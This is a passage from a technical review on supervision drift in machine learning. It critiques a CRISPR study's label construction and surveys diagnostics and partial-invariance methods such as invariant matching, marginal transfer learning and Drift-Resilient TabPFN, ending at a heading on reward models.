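The table shows how well three kinds of model predicted this label. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalises large weights, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees. R² is the share of the label's variance that a model explains, and a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

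| Training and test data | Ridge, rank correlation | Ridge, R² | Random forest, rank correlation | XGBoost, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT Day 2 for both | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0.386 |
| K562 Day 2, then HEK293FT Day 2 | 0.399 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| HEK293FT Day 2, then HEK293FT Day 7 | 0.008 | −0.145 | 0.139 | 0.056 |

The models transferred fairly well between cell lines but failed almost completely over time. The correlation between abundance and label followed the same pattern, at −0.468 in HEK293FT on Day 2, −0.282 in K562 on Day 2 and −0.001 in HEK293FT on Day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the link between features and supervision had broken down by Day 7, and that comparing these correlations could have given early warning.

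### A label that shares its measurements with the features

The way the label was calculated may explain much of this result. Let A be a transcript's measurement in HEK293FT on Day 2 and B its measurement on Day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues describe the label as the Day 7 minus Day 2 response but give no formula, even in their appendix on how they constructed it. The simplest reading is Y = B − A, which for logarithmic measurements is the logarithm of the ratio between the two days. In that case,

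Cov(Y, B) − Cov(Y, A) = Cov(Y, B − A) = Var(Y).

The label's covariance with the Day 7 feature then exceeds its covariance with the Day 2 feature by the label's variance, regardless of what happened in the cells. So the association must change unless every transcript has the same label.

A simple model comes close to the published figures. Suppose each Day 2 measurement equals the Day 7 measurement plus unrelated variation, which makes up 22% of the variance on Day 2. The label is then this variation with its sign reversed. It correlates at −0.47 with the Day 2 feature and at zero with the Day 7 feature. A linear rule learned on Day 2 has an R² of 0.22 on Day 2 and −0.17 on Day 7, compared with the reported 0.356 and −0.145. The same pattern could arise without any biological change in how transcripts respond, although this does not prove that the label is a plain difference between the two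 measurements, and the published correlations use ranks.

The unrelated variation could come from the laboratory method. According to the paper's reference list, both Day 2 samples come from sequencing messenger RNA, with 495 million and 435 million reads, while the Day 7 sample comes from sequencing total RNA, with 73 million reads. The day and the method changed together, but the two cell lines were compared on the same day with the same method. The change of method alone might explain why the models transferred between cell lines but not over time.

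Shoeibi and colleagues argued that if information had leaked from the test data into the label, the Day 7 scores would have been higher. But when the label is a plain difference, B − A, leakage lowers those scores. A model trained on Day 2 learns that high values of A go with low values of B − A, and this rule fails when B replaces A.

Each transcript has the same label in all three contexts, so only the features changed. P(Y|X) may well differ between the contexts, which would meet the paper's definition of supervision drift, but such a difference is not evidence that the labels were produced differently.

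### The study's robustness checks

Shoeibi and colleagues recalculated the labels so that no transcript used in the evaluation contributed to its own label. With these labels, ridge regression's rank correlation was 0.205 within HEK293FT on Day 2, −0.205 between cell lines and 0.064 over time. They describe this as the same qualitative pattern, but the contrast that motivated the warning sign had disappeared, because transfer between cell lines now failed too, and did worse than transfer over time.

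Giving the model an indicator of the context made no difference to any score. The indicator could not have helped, because each model was trained in a single context. It had the same value for every training example, so the model could not learn what a different value would mean.

Another check correlated the change in feature–label association with predictive performance across six pairs of contexts, giving −0.239 for ridge regression and −0.478 for random forests. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which for a rank correlation with six points requires a magnitude of about 0.89. The six pairs come from three contexts, so each pair is counted in both directions. The change in association is the same in both directions, so it may take only three distinct values.

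Rank within a sample rises whenever abundance does, so the two features must have the same rank correlation with the label. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation either.

Shoeibi and colleagues did not run IRM or any other invariant method, so their study provides no direct evidence on how these methods respond to a change of supervision. They leave the connection with invariant methods to future work. IRM would have needed at least two training contexts.

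### What a stable correlation can and cannot show

The warning sign could still be useful elsewhere, since it takes little computation and no retraining. But it requires labels from both contexts, so it cannot be used for a hospital that has not yet labelled any data. It can also give false alarms and miss real changes.

The correlation between a feature and a label can change even when the relation between them stays the same. Suppose that at two clinics, lung damage equals dust exposure plus noise with a variance of 1. If exposure has a variance of 4 at the first clinic and 0.25 at the second, its correlation with damage is 0.89 at the first and 0.45 at the second. This drop is almost as large as the one between Day 2 and Day 7, but it is due entirely to covariate shift.

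The correlation can also stay nearly the same when the labelling changes. The first of the two hospitals records pneumonia above severity 3 and the second above severity 5. If the films are spread evenly from 0 to 10, severity has a correlation of 0.79 with the label at the first hospital and 0.87 at the second. The difference of 0.07 is less than half of the 0.186 that Shoeibi and colleagues regard as relatively stable, yet the hospitals disagree on a fifth of the films. If a miscalibrated instrument adds the same amount to every numerical label, the correlation does not change.

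Shoeibi and colleagues offer a theorem linking stable feature importance to transfer. It assumes that some features have the same relation to the true target in every context and that one fixed rule turns the target into labels, so it does not cover a change of supervision.

### What other diagnostics need

Most monitoring tools use only inputs, because labels from a new setting are scarce. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift assume P(Y|X) has not changed.

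Monitoring a model's explanations has the same limit. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a second classifier to distinguish the contributions on new data from those on old data. If the classifier succeeds, the model is behaving differently. But for a fixed model, the contributions depend only on the inputs, so two hospitals with identical films and different thresholds would produce identical explanations. Mougan and colleagues say that their method cannot detect concept shift. Detecting it requires labelled new data.

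The diagnostics in the table differ mainly in which labels they need.

| Diagnostic | What it needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on inputs or explanations | Unlabelled data from the new setting | The inputs have changed |
| Double labelling | The same items labelled by both sources, with some repeats | The sources label differently |
| Trusted labels | An accurate reference for a random sample | A source departs from the true target |
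| Leaving out one environment | Labels from several environments | The model does worse there, for whatever reason |
| Tests of residuals or of P(Y given X) | Labels from both settings and overlapping inputs | P(Y given X) differs, or the fitted model is inaccurate |
| Optimal-transport estimate | Labels from both settings | P(Y given X) differs by roughly the estimated amount, if labels have little noise |

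### Labelling the same items twice

Double labelling is the most direct test of a change in supervision. If readers from two hospitals label the same films, a systematic difference between their labels can only come from the labelling, as with the relabelled NIH X-rays. The new hospital's readers can do this before deployment by labelling a few hundred old films before the model is used on any of their patients.

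Official statisticians use this method when definitions change. A new revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) can make deaths from some cause appear to rise or fall. The US CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* describes "bridge-coding" studies, in which coders classify one year's deaths under both the old and the new revision. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports such a study for the move to ICD-10, using a large subset of the death certificates filed in 1996.

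Such a study produces a comparability ratio for each cause. If the new revision assigns 70 deaths to a cause for every 100 under the old one, the ratio is 0.7, and an old death rate of 20 per 100,000 becomes 14. CDC cautions that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, which can have different mixes of causes. A ratio also corrects only the total and doesn't identify which deaths moved to a different cause, which a developer needs to know to retrain a classifier.

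The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives its current scorers a pool of answers that earlier scorers have already marked. NCES, which runs the assessment, compares agreement between the two years with agreement among scorers in the earlier year. For questions worth two or three points, the two figures should be within 8 percent of each other.

Disagreement between two sources of labels needs to be compared with ordinary disagreement, because people also contradict themselves. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those its two annotators labelled. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of them and the other for 67. Two sources that disagree on a fifth of items may therefore be following the same standard.

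For yes-or-no labels, simple algebra separates the two kinds of disagreement. Let a be the probability that source A labels a given item positive, and b the probability that source B does. If repeated labels are independent, A contradicts itself with probability 2a(1 − a), B contradicts itself with probability 2b(1 − b), and the two contradict each other with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Therefore,

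disagreement between sources − average disagreement within sources = (a − b)²,

averaged over the items. If the sources follow the same standard with the same reliability, the result is zero however noisy they are. For the hospitals with thresholds of 3 and 5, it is 20 percentage points. If the sources differ only in their error rates, at 5% and 20%, it is about 2 points, and the difference shows up mainly in how often each source contradicts itself. Annotators who remember their first answer will seem too consistent, which inflates the result.

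The direction of the changes can also help show whether an annotator's standard has changed. McNemar's test uses only the items whose label changed, and tests whether changes in each direction are equally likely. In the study of research papers, the first annotator changed the label to "annoying" on three repeats and away from it on four, while the second changed it to "annoying" on two and away from it on none. Neither result is significant, but with only two changes the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. A result needs at least six changes, all in one direction, to reach the 5% level. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There were too few hidden repeats to determine whether that annotator's standard had changed.

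Double labelling takes little effort with a language model, which can relabel a fixed set of items after every update. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing this audit set at the start. Its example tracks Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, between the model and a human consensus. Kappa falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which is within tolerance, and to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision, which triggers a warning. Comparing the old and new labels directly is also useful, because kappa could stay at 0.61 even if the model replaced one set of mistakes with another.

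### A small set of trusted labels

Double labelling shows that two sources differ, but not which one is right. Finding that out requires some labels that closely match the true target, such as laboratory test results.

Testing a few patients can be enough to settle the earlier example, in which hospital A labels 40% of similar-looking films as pneumonia and hospital B labels 55%. Hospital B could test 20 of the patients it labelled positive. If B's patients are simply sicker, all 20 would be ill. If B's readers instead mark a quarter of healthy patients as ill, 15 of every 55 patients with positive labels are healthy, so the hospital would expect to find five or six healthy patients among the 20, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%.

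The sample that experts check has to be random, because the error rate among doubtful cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) tested random checks on a system that labels cells in images of colon tissue. The data had 1,374 expert labels from 37 rounds of annotation, and the system received a random tenth of them, about 137. Its cumulative error stayed close to the 10% target even though the mix of cells drifted as the expert moved around the slide.

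With 137 checks, an estimated error rate of 10% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Each round had only about four checks, so they could reveal a gradual or lasting change but not a brief one. The experts' judgments must also be closer to the target than the labels they check. Radiologists trained at hospital B might confirm B's labels because they share the hospital's habits.

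### Comparing environments that have their own labels

Often each item has labels only from its own environment. A developer can then train on all the environments but one and test on the one held out, repeating this for each environment, as in one of DomainBed's rules for choosing settings. This measures how well a model handles differences like those already in the data, but a poor score can have several causes. For example, noisier labels in the held-out environment raise the measured error of even a perfect model.

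A sharper test, borrowed from invariant causal prediction, compares a pooled model's residuals (recorded labels minus predictions) between environments. For the hospitals with thresholds of 3 and 5, a well-fitted pooled model predicts 0.5 for films between those severities. The residuals for these films are +0.5 at the first hospital and −0.5 at the second, and the residuals for all other films are zero. Averaged over all films, the residuals are only +0.1 and −0.1, so a single average could hide the change. Plotting residuals against severity shows the change and where it occurs.

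An inaccurate model can cause a false alarm. If the true relation is curved and the model is a straight line, two hospitals with different mixes of patients will have different residuals even when P(Y|X) is the same. Comparing averages can also miss changes in the spread or extremes of numerical labels.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, propose a test that compares whole distributions:

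1. Fit a generator to each environment's data, meaning a model that can draw plausible labels for any input.
2. Use hospital B's generator to draw labels for hospital A's films, and A's generator to draw labels for B's films.
3. Compare the real labels with the generated ones on the same films.

If P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, the real and generated labels should match. The test multiplies the discrepancies from the two hospitals, so in that case small errors in the generators affect the result only through their product. With 10,000 films, each generator could be off by somewhat less than 0.1 on a suitable scale and the product would still be below 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error.

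The test requires overlapping inputs, because a generator has no basis for labelling films unlike any it has seen. Gao and colleagues point out that the problem is much simpler when both sets of labels belong to the same inputs. It then becomes an ordinary two-sample comparison, which is another reason for double labelling.

*WATCH* (2025) monitors a deployed model by first adjusting for an expected change in the inputs, then checking whether new labelled examples look unusual. An alarm can mean that P(Y|X) has changed or that the adjustment was inaccurate. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) identifies the features that contribute to a change in P(Y|X). A team could use these features to decide which section of two coding manuals to compare first.

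### Estimating the size of the shift

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* estimates how far P(Y|X) has moved. It uses optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. A small added term spreads each input's pairing over several others. The size of the shift is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. This is still well defined when the two environments share no inputs, but it then compares films that are only similar.

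In practice, each film usually has one label, so the estimate is

Σ_ij γ_ij · |Y_i − Y_j|,

where γ_ij is the weight of the pair formed by source film i and target film j. This replaces the distance between two distributions with the distance between two single labels. If films with a certain appearance have a 50% chance of a positive label at both hospitals, nothing has changed, but two labels drawn at random differ half the time. The estimate is then 0.5 when the true shift is zero.

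The paper measured this bias in a simulation with a true shift of 1.0.

| Standard deviation of the label noise | True shift | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.73 |

The estimate is therefore most reliable for precise measurements and least reliable for noisy labels, which are the ones that make developers suspicious about supervision. Developers can check for the problem by splitting one environment at random into two halves and estimating the shift between them. The true shift is zero, so any larger estimate reflects noise. However, subtracting this estimate from the one between environments would overcorrect. With a noise level of 0.5, random halves would give an estimate of at least 0.56, while the bias in the simulation was only 0.14.

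The paper also applied the estimate to data on the heat stability of enzymes, with 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as separate targets. An error bound that combines the shift in inputs with the shift in P(Y|X) closely followed the model's actual error. The paper attributes the poor results in a public competition on these data to a large shift in P(Y|X). Unrecorded properties of the enzymes could cause such a shift. Like the WhyShift decomposition, the estimate measures the change in P(Y|X) but does not show whether it came from a change in the labelling or in the world.

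### A procedure for two label sources

Suppose readers at hospitals A and B have each labelled their own hospital's patients for pneumonia, and a team wants to know whether it can pool the two sets of labels. The figures below are invented.

1. **Read the documentation.** The team compares the coding manuals and checks whether either label was calculated from a measurement that is also a feature. This costs little and might have exposed the problem in the CRISPR study.

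2. **Label a shared sample.** The team draws 200 films at random from each hospital and mixes them. Both groups of readers label all 400 films twice, without knowing where a film came from or which ones are repeats.

3. **Subtract the ordinary disagreement.** A's readers contradict themselves on 8% of films and B's on 10%, an average of 9%. The two groups disagree with each other on 22%. The excess of 13 points is well beyond sampling error for 400 films, so the groups label differently.

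4. **Look at the pattern.** Of the 88 films on which the groups disagree in the first round, only B's readers mark 70 as pneumonia and only A's readers mark 18. Equal standards would give about 44 each. If most of the 70 are borderline films, B probably has a lower threshold. If they share a particular finding, the definitions probably differ. The team repeats the comparison for important patient groups.

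5. **Check against the true target.** The team obtains laboratory results for a random sample of the films, with extra ones from among the 88. If B's additional cases are mostly real, A's readers are missing disease. If the label records a judgement that has no external reference, the team has to decide whose standard it wants the model to follow.

6. **Hold the labelling fixed and compare the patients.** A's readers have now labelled films from both hospitals. The team fits a model to these labels alone and compares the residuals for A's films with those for B's. A difference suggests that the patients differ in some way the films do not show, and relabelling will not remove it. With 200 films per hospital, only a fairly large difference would be detectable.

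7. **Keep the sample.** When either hospital changes its manual, staff or software, its readers label the same 400 films again. New films would mix a change in labelling with a change in patients.

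## Can a weaker form of invariance survive?

When P(Y|X) differs between two hospitals, a developer can no longer look for one rule that suits both. Some methods instead let P(Y|X) vary and keep only part of the relation between X and Y fixed. They usually rely on data from the new setting to estimate the rest, so most are forms of domain adaptation. What they can do about a change of supervision depends largely on which data they use.

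### The invariant matching property

Invariant causal prediction assumes that nothing intervenes on the label. Du and Xiang (2022) drop this assumption for linear models in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*. Their idea is that a change in the rule producing the label also shows up in anything the label affects.

The dust clinics can illustrate their main example. Let

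damage = a·exposure + smoking + noise, and

breathlessness = damage + exposure + noise.

The number a depends on the type of dust and differs between clinics, while everything else stays the same. If exposure, smoking and both noise terms are independent, normally distributed and have a variance of 1, the best prediction of damage from the other three variables is

½(a − 1)·exposure + ½·smoking + ½·breathlessness.

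No single set of weights works at every clinic, because the weight on exposure depends on a. A new clinic that has never measured lung damage cannot estimate a directly. But it can regress breathlessness on exposure and smoking, which gives (1 + a)·exposure + smoking. Substituting this into the best prediction removes a:

predicted damage = ½·(breathlessness predicted from exposure and smoking) − exposure + ½·(observed breathlessness).

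These weights are the same at every clinic. Du and Xiang's name for such a relation is the invariant matching property. In general form,

E_e[Y | X_S] = λ·E_e[X_k | X_R] + η·X,

where the expectations are linear regressions within environment e, X_S and X_R are chosen sets of features, X_k is a single feature, and λ and η are the same in every environment.

The gain can be large. At a training clinic where a = 1, the best rule gives exposure no weight. At a new clinic where a = 3, the correct weight is 1, and the old rule's average squared error is 1.5. The matching rule achieves the lowest possible error, 0.5, if the new clinic has enough unlabelled patients for an accurate regression.

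The method relies on differences between environments to learn λ and η, so it needs labelled data from at least two clinics with different values of a. Within one clinic, predicted breathlessness is a weighted sum of exposure and smoking, so many choices of weights fit the data equally well.

The label must also have a child, meaning a feature that it directly affects, and the rule producing that child must not change. Coughing would not qualify in the earlier clinics example, because some clinics prescribe more cough medicine than others. If the noise in damage varies between clinics, the relation above also fails, because the right weight for observed breathlessness varies too. A weaker relation still holds in that case, because predicted breathlessness minus exposure still equals a·exposure + smoking, which is the best prediction of damage from its causes alone.

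Du and Xiang tested the method on daily COVID-19 cases in US cities and counties from March to September 2020. They trained on five places in the west and tested on eight others, mostly in the east. In the four test places with fewer cases, the method's average squared error was 0.117, compared with 0.168 for ordinary least squares. In the four with more cases, it was 0.506, compared with 0.554. The gain in the places with fewer cases comes entirely from New York County, and least squares does slightly better on average in the other three. Stabilised regression, which requires full invariance, found no acceptable set of features, and Du and Xiang take this as a sign that the usual invariance assumption was false.

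### Environment-label separation

Goddard and Xiang (2026) extend the approach to classification in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, published in November. They look for features X_S for which

P_e(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ_y can vary only with the label, and ψ_e only with the environment. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation. A developer can learn ρ_y from the labelled training environments and ψ_e from unlabelled data in the new environment.

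A child of the label provides both functions. Let Y be 1 for workers with lung damage and 2 for those without, and let C be a breathing-test score that depends on damage and exposure in the same way at every clinic. Write g_1(x) and g_2(x) for the average scores of workers with and without damage at exposure x. The average score of all workers at that exposure is then

E_e[C | x] = g_1(x)·P_e(Y = 1 | x) + g_2(x)·(1 − P_e(Y = 1 | x)).

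Solving for the unknown probability gives

P_e(Y = 1 | x) = (E_e[C | x] − g_2(x)) / (g_1(x) − g_2(x)).

The training clinics supply g_1 and g_2, and the new clinic supplies the average on the left of the numerator, so we can compute P(Y|X) at the new clinic without any labels from that clinic. If the two groups average 2 and −1, and workers at the new clinic with this exposure average 0.5, the probability of damage is (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.5. At a training clinic where the average was 1.4, it would have been 0.8.

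This is the calculation developers use to estimate label frequencies under label shift, repeated at each value of x. Label shift allows only the overall share of damaged lungs to change, whereas here the share can change by a different amount at each level of exposure.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how far apart the group averages are. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, 100 unlabelled workers at one exposure level give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Labelling those workers would reduce it only to 5 points. If the group averages were only 0.5 apart, the standard error without labels would be about 21 points.

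The estimate also depends on the child's rule staying fixed. If the new clinic's breathing test reads 0.6 too high, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and the estimated probability from 50% to 70%. The unlabelled data would look the same if damage had really increased.

L classes have L − 1 unknown probabilities, so the method needs L − 1 suitable children and solves a system of linear equations at each x. Goddard and Xiang also offer a version that needs only one child but assumes the probabilities follow a logistic formula. Hidden causes of the label are a problem only if they also affect a child.

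The final classifier uses only X_S. In the example, the method uses the breathing tests to estimate the clinic's overall relation between exposure and damage, but discards useful information by leaving a worker's own score out of the prediction. If the scores are normally distributed within each group, a score of 2 raises a worker's probability of damage from 50% to 99%. Using the score this way requires its whole distribution within each group to be the same everywhere, while Goddard and Xiang's method requires only the group averages to be the same.

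A developer may not know which features are children of the label. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries many combinations of children and other features. It scores each combination by its estimated test error rate, plus a penalty if the average errors in predicting the child differ between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so with many features the algorithm can search only some of them. The penalty also cannot detect a child whose rule first changes in the new environment.

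### Simulations and the light tunnel

In Goddard and Xiang's simulations, the weights linking the label to its causes were between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 at test. The averages of the causes also changed from positive to negative, but the rules generating the label's children stayed the same. With two classes and one child, the method reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression. Stabilised regression rarely found any acceptable features, so its predictions were mostly random.

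The data satisfied the method's central assumption by design, and the competing methods did not use the unlabelled test data to adapt. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold or how the method compares with other forms of domain adaptation. Accuracy was lower for problems with up to six classes and a single child, though still above the baselines.

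The second test used a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which researchers control lamps and polarising filters and record light-sensor readings. The task was to infer from the other variables whether the main lamp's green level was low, medium or high. Each of three environments restricted the lamp to a different range of brightness, and Goddard and Xiang held out each environment in turn. The neural-network version of their method beat all the baselines in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most 50% when the low or high range was held out and 25% when the medium range was.

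These are real measurements, but the environments differ in how often each brightness occurs. The sensors respond to a given brightness in the same way in every environment, so the change is close to label shift, and no annotator's rule changes.

### Labels that affect nothing in the data

A radiologist records a label after looking at a film, so the label cannot affect the film and has no child among the film's features. Du and Xiang say of their own method that if the label has no child, unlabelled test data contain no information about the new P(Y|X), and the problem has no solution. The hospitals with thresholds of 3 and 5 are an example, since their films are identical.

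The disease affects the film, so the film's features are arguably children of the true target Z. This helps if the training labels are accurate and the world changes. If pneumonia becomes more common among patients of a given age, the method can detect the rise from their films. But it will still predict pneumonia as the training hospitals defined it, even if the new hospital uses a different threshold.

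If the training hospitals use different thresholds, the method no longer has a fixed child. Among films labelled positive, severity averages 6.5 at the hospital with a threshold of 3 and 7.5 at the other. Among those labelled negative, it averages 1.5 and 2.5 respectively. The penalty would count against treating severity as a child, even though the films and the disease are the same at both hospitals.

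An exception arises when the recorded label has consequences that also appear in the data. Suppose doctors at both hospitals give antibiotics to 90% of patients recorded as having pneumonia and 10% of the rest. Among patients with films of severity 4, 90% receive antibiotics at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The formula then gives a probability of a positive label of 1 at the first hospital and 0 at the second, and repeating the calculation for other severities would reveal both hospitals' thresholds. The classifier does not use whether a patient received antibiotics, so it could label new films before anyone had decided on treatment.

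This works only if doctors act on the recorded label and follow the same policy at both hospitals. If they base treatment on their own reading of the film, patients with the same films will receive the same treatment at both hospitals, and the method will wrongly indicate that the labels agree too. A hospital that keeps such treatment records probably also has the diagnoses and would not need to infer them. The method is more useful where diagnoses exist but are confidential, or where nobody has linked them to the films.

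### When the inputs reveal the labelling rule

Even without a child, unlabelled data can help if the distribution of inputs indicates which labelling rule applies. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) develop this approach in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. Their predictor has the form f(P_X, x), where x is the example and P_X is the distribution of inputs in its environment, which the developer estimates from a sample. The predictor learns from many training environments how the right classifier changes with P_X.

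The method measures the similarity of two labelled examples by multiplying the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of the datasets they came from. A prediction in a new environment therefore relies most on examples with similar inputs from similar datasets.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that if P_X determines P(Y|X), the ideal predictor of this kind matches the best classifier in almost every new environment. Some human labelling comes close to meeting this condition. If a teacher gives an A to the best 20% of essays in each class, the mark needed for an A differs between classes, but the essays in a class are enough to work it out. In Blanchard and colleagues' main application, an expert views all of a patient's cells on a set of plots and draws boundaries around one type of blood cell, adjusting the boundaries to the distribution of that patient's cells.

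Blanchard and colleagues tested the method against ordinary pooling. In a synthetic task, points filled an ellipse whose orientation varied between environments, and each point's label showed which side of the long axis it was on. Pooling did no better than chance, however many environments it had, while the new method improved with more environments and examples. The new method also had lower error on simulated satellite signals and in predicting clinicians' symptom scores from the voices of people with Parkinson's disease. On the blood cells, it did better in nearly every setting. They acknowledge that P_X did not fully determine the labelling rule in these applications.

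Zhu and colleagues relied on the same principle when they gave their domain-informed predictor a reviewer's other texts. This principle fails for the two hospitals with identical films. It could partly work if, for example, hospitals with sicker patients tended to set higher thresholds, but learning this tendency would require many training hospitals. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work had left open when marginal transfer works and how to detect its failures.

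### A fixed part and a few recent labels

Labels from the new setting remove the need for a child or an informative P_X. The difficulty is that there may be few of them. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, reduce the number needed by re-estimating only the part of the relation that changes. They consider linear models whose weights vary over time:

Y_t = X_t·γ_t + noise, with γ_t = β + δ_t.

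All the historical data can help estimate β, which stays fixed, but δ_t changes, so estimating it requires recent labels. If the severity score from the earlier example changed over time, β would contain the fixed weight on lung opacity and δ_t the changing weight on inflammation. The fixed part can also be a combination of features, as long as it is uncorrelated with the changing part in every period.

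To find the split, the method divides the history into time windows and looks for groups of feature combinations that are uncorrelated with one another in every window. It assigns the groups whose weights do not change to the fixed part.

The benefit is largest when recent labels are scarce. In Lazzaretto and colleagues' simulations, seven of ten dimensions were fixed and the noise had a variance of 0.64. If the history is long and the split between fixed and changing dimensions is known, refitting all ten weights on m recent examples gives a squared error at least 0.64 × 7/m higher than refitting only the three that change. This lower bound is 0.30 for 15 recent examples and 0.04 for 100. Finding the split takes a lot of data, and with a short history the method can misclassify part of the changing relation as fixed.

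Lazzaretto and colleagues also used the light tunnel, this time to predict the reading of an infrared sensor from the settings of three lights. Light from the main lamp passes through two polarisers, and the angle between them determines how much of that light reaches the sensor. The method did not receive this angle. The polarisers do not affect the other two lights, which are next to the sensor.

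| Model fitted to the first 7,000 observations | R², first 7,000 observations | R², last 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part only | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Model with the best worst-case performance over the history | 0.477 | −2.194 |

When the angle moved outside its usual range, the two ordinary models became much worse than a constant prediction. The fixed part alone was slightly better than a constant prediction, explaining only 6% of the variance. Adding a changing part fitted to the latest eight labelled observations gave the best results, though they were only slightly better than those from refitting the whole model on the same eight. Only one of the three dimensions was fixed, so keeping it did little to reduce how much had to be refitted.

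### Adapting with a few dozen labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, start from features that may make the old and new relations easier to reconcile, rather than trying to identify a fixed part. They write each row of a table as text, such as "The age is 40", and use a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They train a small neural network to predict the label from these embeddings in one US state, then continue training it on 32 labelled examples from another.

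The study covered 7,650 pairs of states in three census tasks. The next table gives the share of pairs in which the method did best, counting only pairs where the best method led the second best by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Embeddings without further training | Embeddings with further training on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

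On the insurance task, the further training raised performance by an average of 1.2 points, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. Adding an embedding of the Wikipedia text on each state's economy raised it by another 1.4 points on average. Even the version without further training used 32 labels from the new state to choose its settings, so the full procedure needs more than 32. The study used only one training environment at a time, which ruled out a comparison with IRM.

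Zeng and colleagues attribute the shifts in these data to missing variables, not to changes in labelling. But labels from the new annotators contain information about their rule, whatever caused the change. Suppose a model ranks films correctly by severity and uses a threshold of 3, while a new hospital uses 5. With 32 randomly chosen labelled films from that hospital, the developer could set the new threshold halfway between the most severe negative film and the least severe positive one. This threshold would be off by about 0.16 on average, and the model would disagree with the hospital's labels on about 1.6% of films, down from 20%.

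This works so well because only one number has changed and the labels contain no noise. A new definition that changes the weights of many findings would take far more than 32 labels to learn. A developer who has already asked the new readers to label a shared sample as a check can reuse those labels here, but will need other labels to measure the adapted model's accuracy. As with any fine-tuning on local labels, copying the new threshold helps only if the developer wants to predict the hospital's records.

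### Extrapolating past drift

All the labels may come from the past, with no data yet from the period in which the model will be used. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, treat past changes as a trend and extrapolate it. Their model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes a whole labelled dataset as input and predicts labels for new rows without further training.

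The transformer learned to do this from millions of artificial datasets. A randomly chosen causal model generated each dataset, and a second causal model changed the strength of some causal links over time. During training, the transformer received data from earlier periods and predicted labels in later ones. Given a real dataset with dates, it can infer how P(Y|X) has been changing and extrapolate that change to later periods.

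Helli and colleagues tested it on 18 small and medium-sized datasets, eight of them synthetic. It reached 74.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.832, compared with 68.8% and 0.786 for the strongest baseline. The baselines included standard tree-based models and the methods from Wild-Time.

The approach can handle a change of supervision that follows a pattern. If a hospital's threshold was 3.0 two years ago, 3.5 last year and 4.0 this year, 4.5 is a sensible forecast for next year, whereas pooling the three years would give about 3.5. The approach does not help when a new coding manual takes effect overnight, because the earlier labels contain no sign of the change.

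The gains in the next table come from different tasks and baselines, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed beyond labelled training data | Main assumption | Measured gain | Can it handle a change in the annotators' rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant matching property | Unlabelled data from the new setting | Linear relations, and a child of the label with a fixed rule | COVID-19 squared error of 0.117 against 0.168, and 0.506 against 0.554 | Only if the recorded label affects a feature |
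| Environment-label separation | Unlabelled data from the new setting | Enough children of the label with fixed rules | About 95% accuracy against 45–50% in simulations | Only if the recorded label affects a feature |
| Marginal transfer learning | Unlabelled data from the new setting, and many training environments | The distribution of inputs indicates the labelling rule | Lower error than pooling on one synthetic and three applied tasks | Only if the inputs reveal the rule |
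| Invariant subspace decomposition | A few recent labels for the changing part | Linear relations, part of which stays fixed | R² of 0.06 against −10.7 without recent labels; a small gain over refitting with them | Yes, with recent labels |
| Language-model embeddings | 32 labels from the new setting, plus others to choose settings | A few labels are enough to correct the old relation | 1.2 points on average from the 32 labels, and 5.4 in the hardest pairs, on the insurance task | Yes, if the new annotators supply the labels |
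| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Dates for the training data | Past drift continues in a similar way | 74.4% accuracy against 68.8% | Only if the rule drifts in a regular way |

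## Does the same problem arise with reward models and weaker supervisors?

Language models also learn from labels whose source changes. Raters differ, companies revise their guidelines, and AI judges or smaller models do some of the labelling that people used to do.

### Reward models

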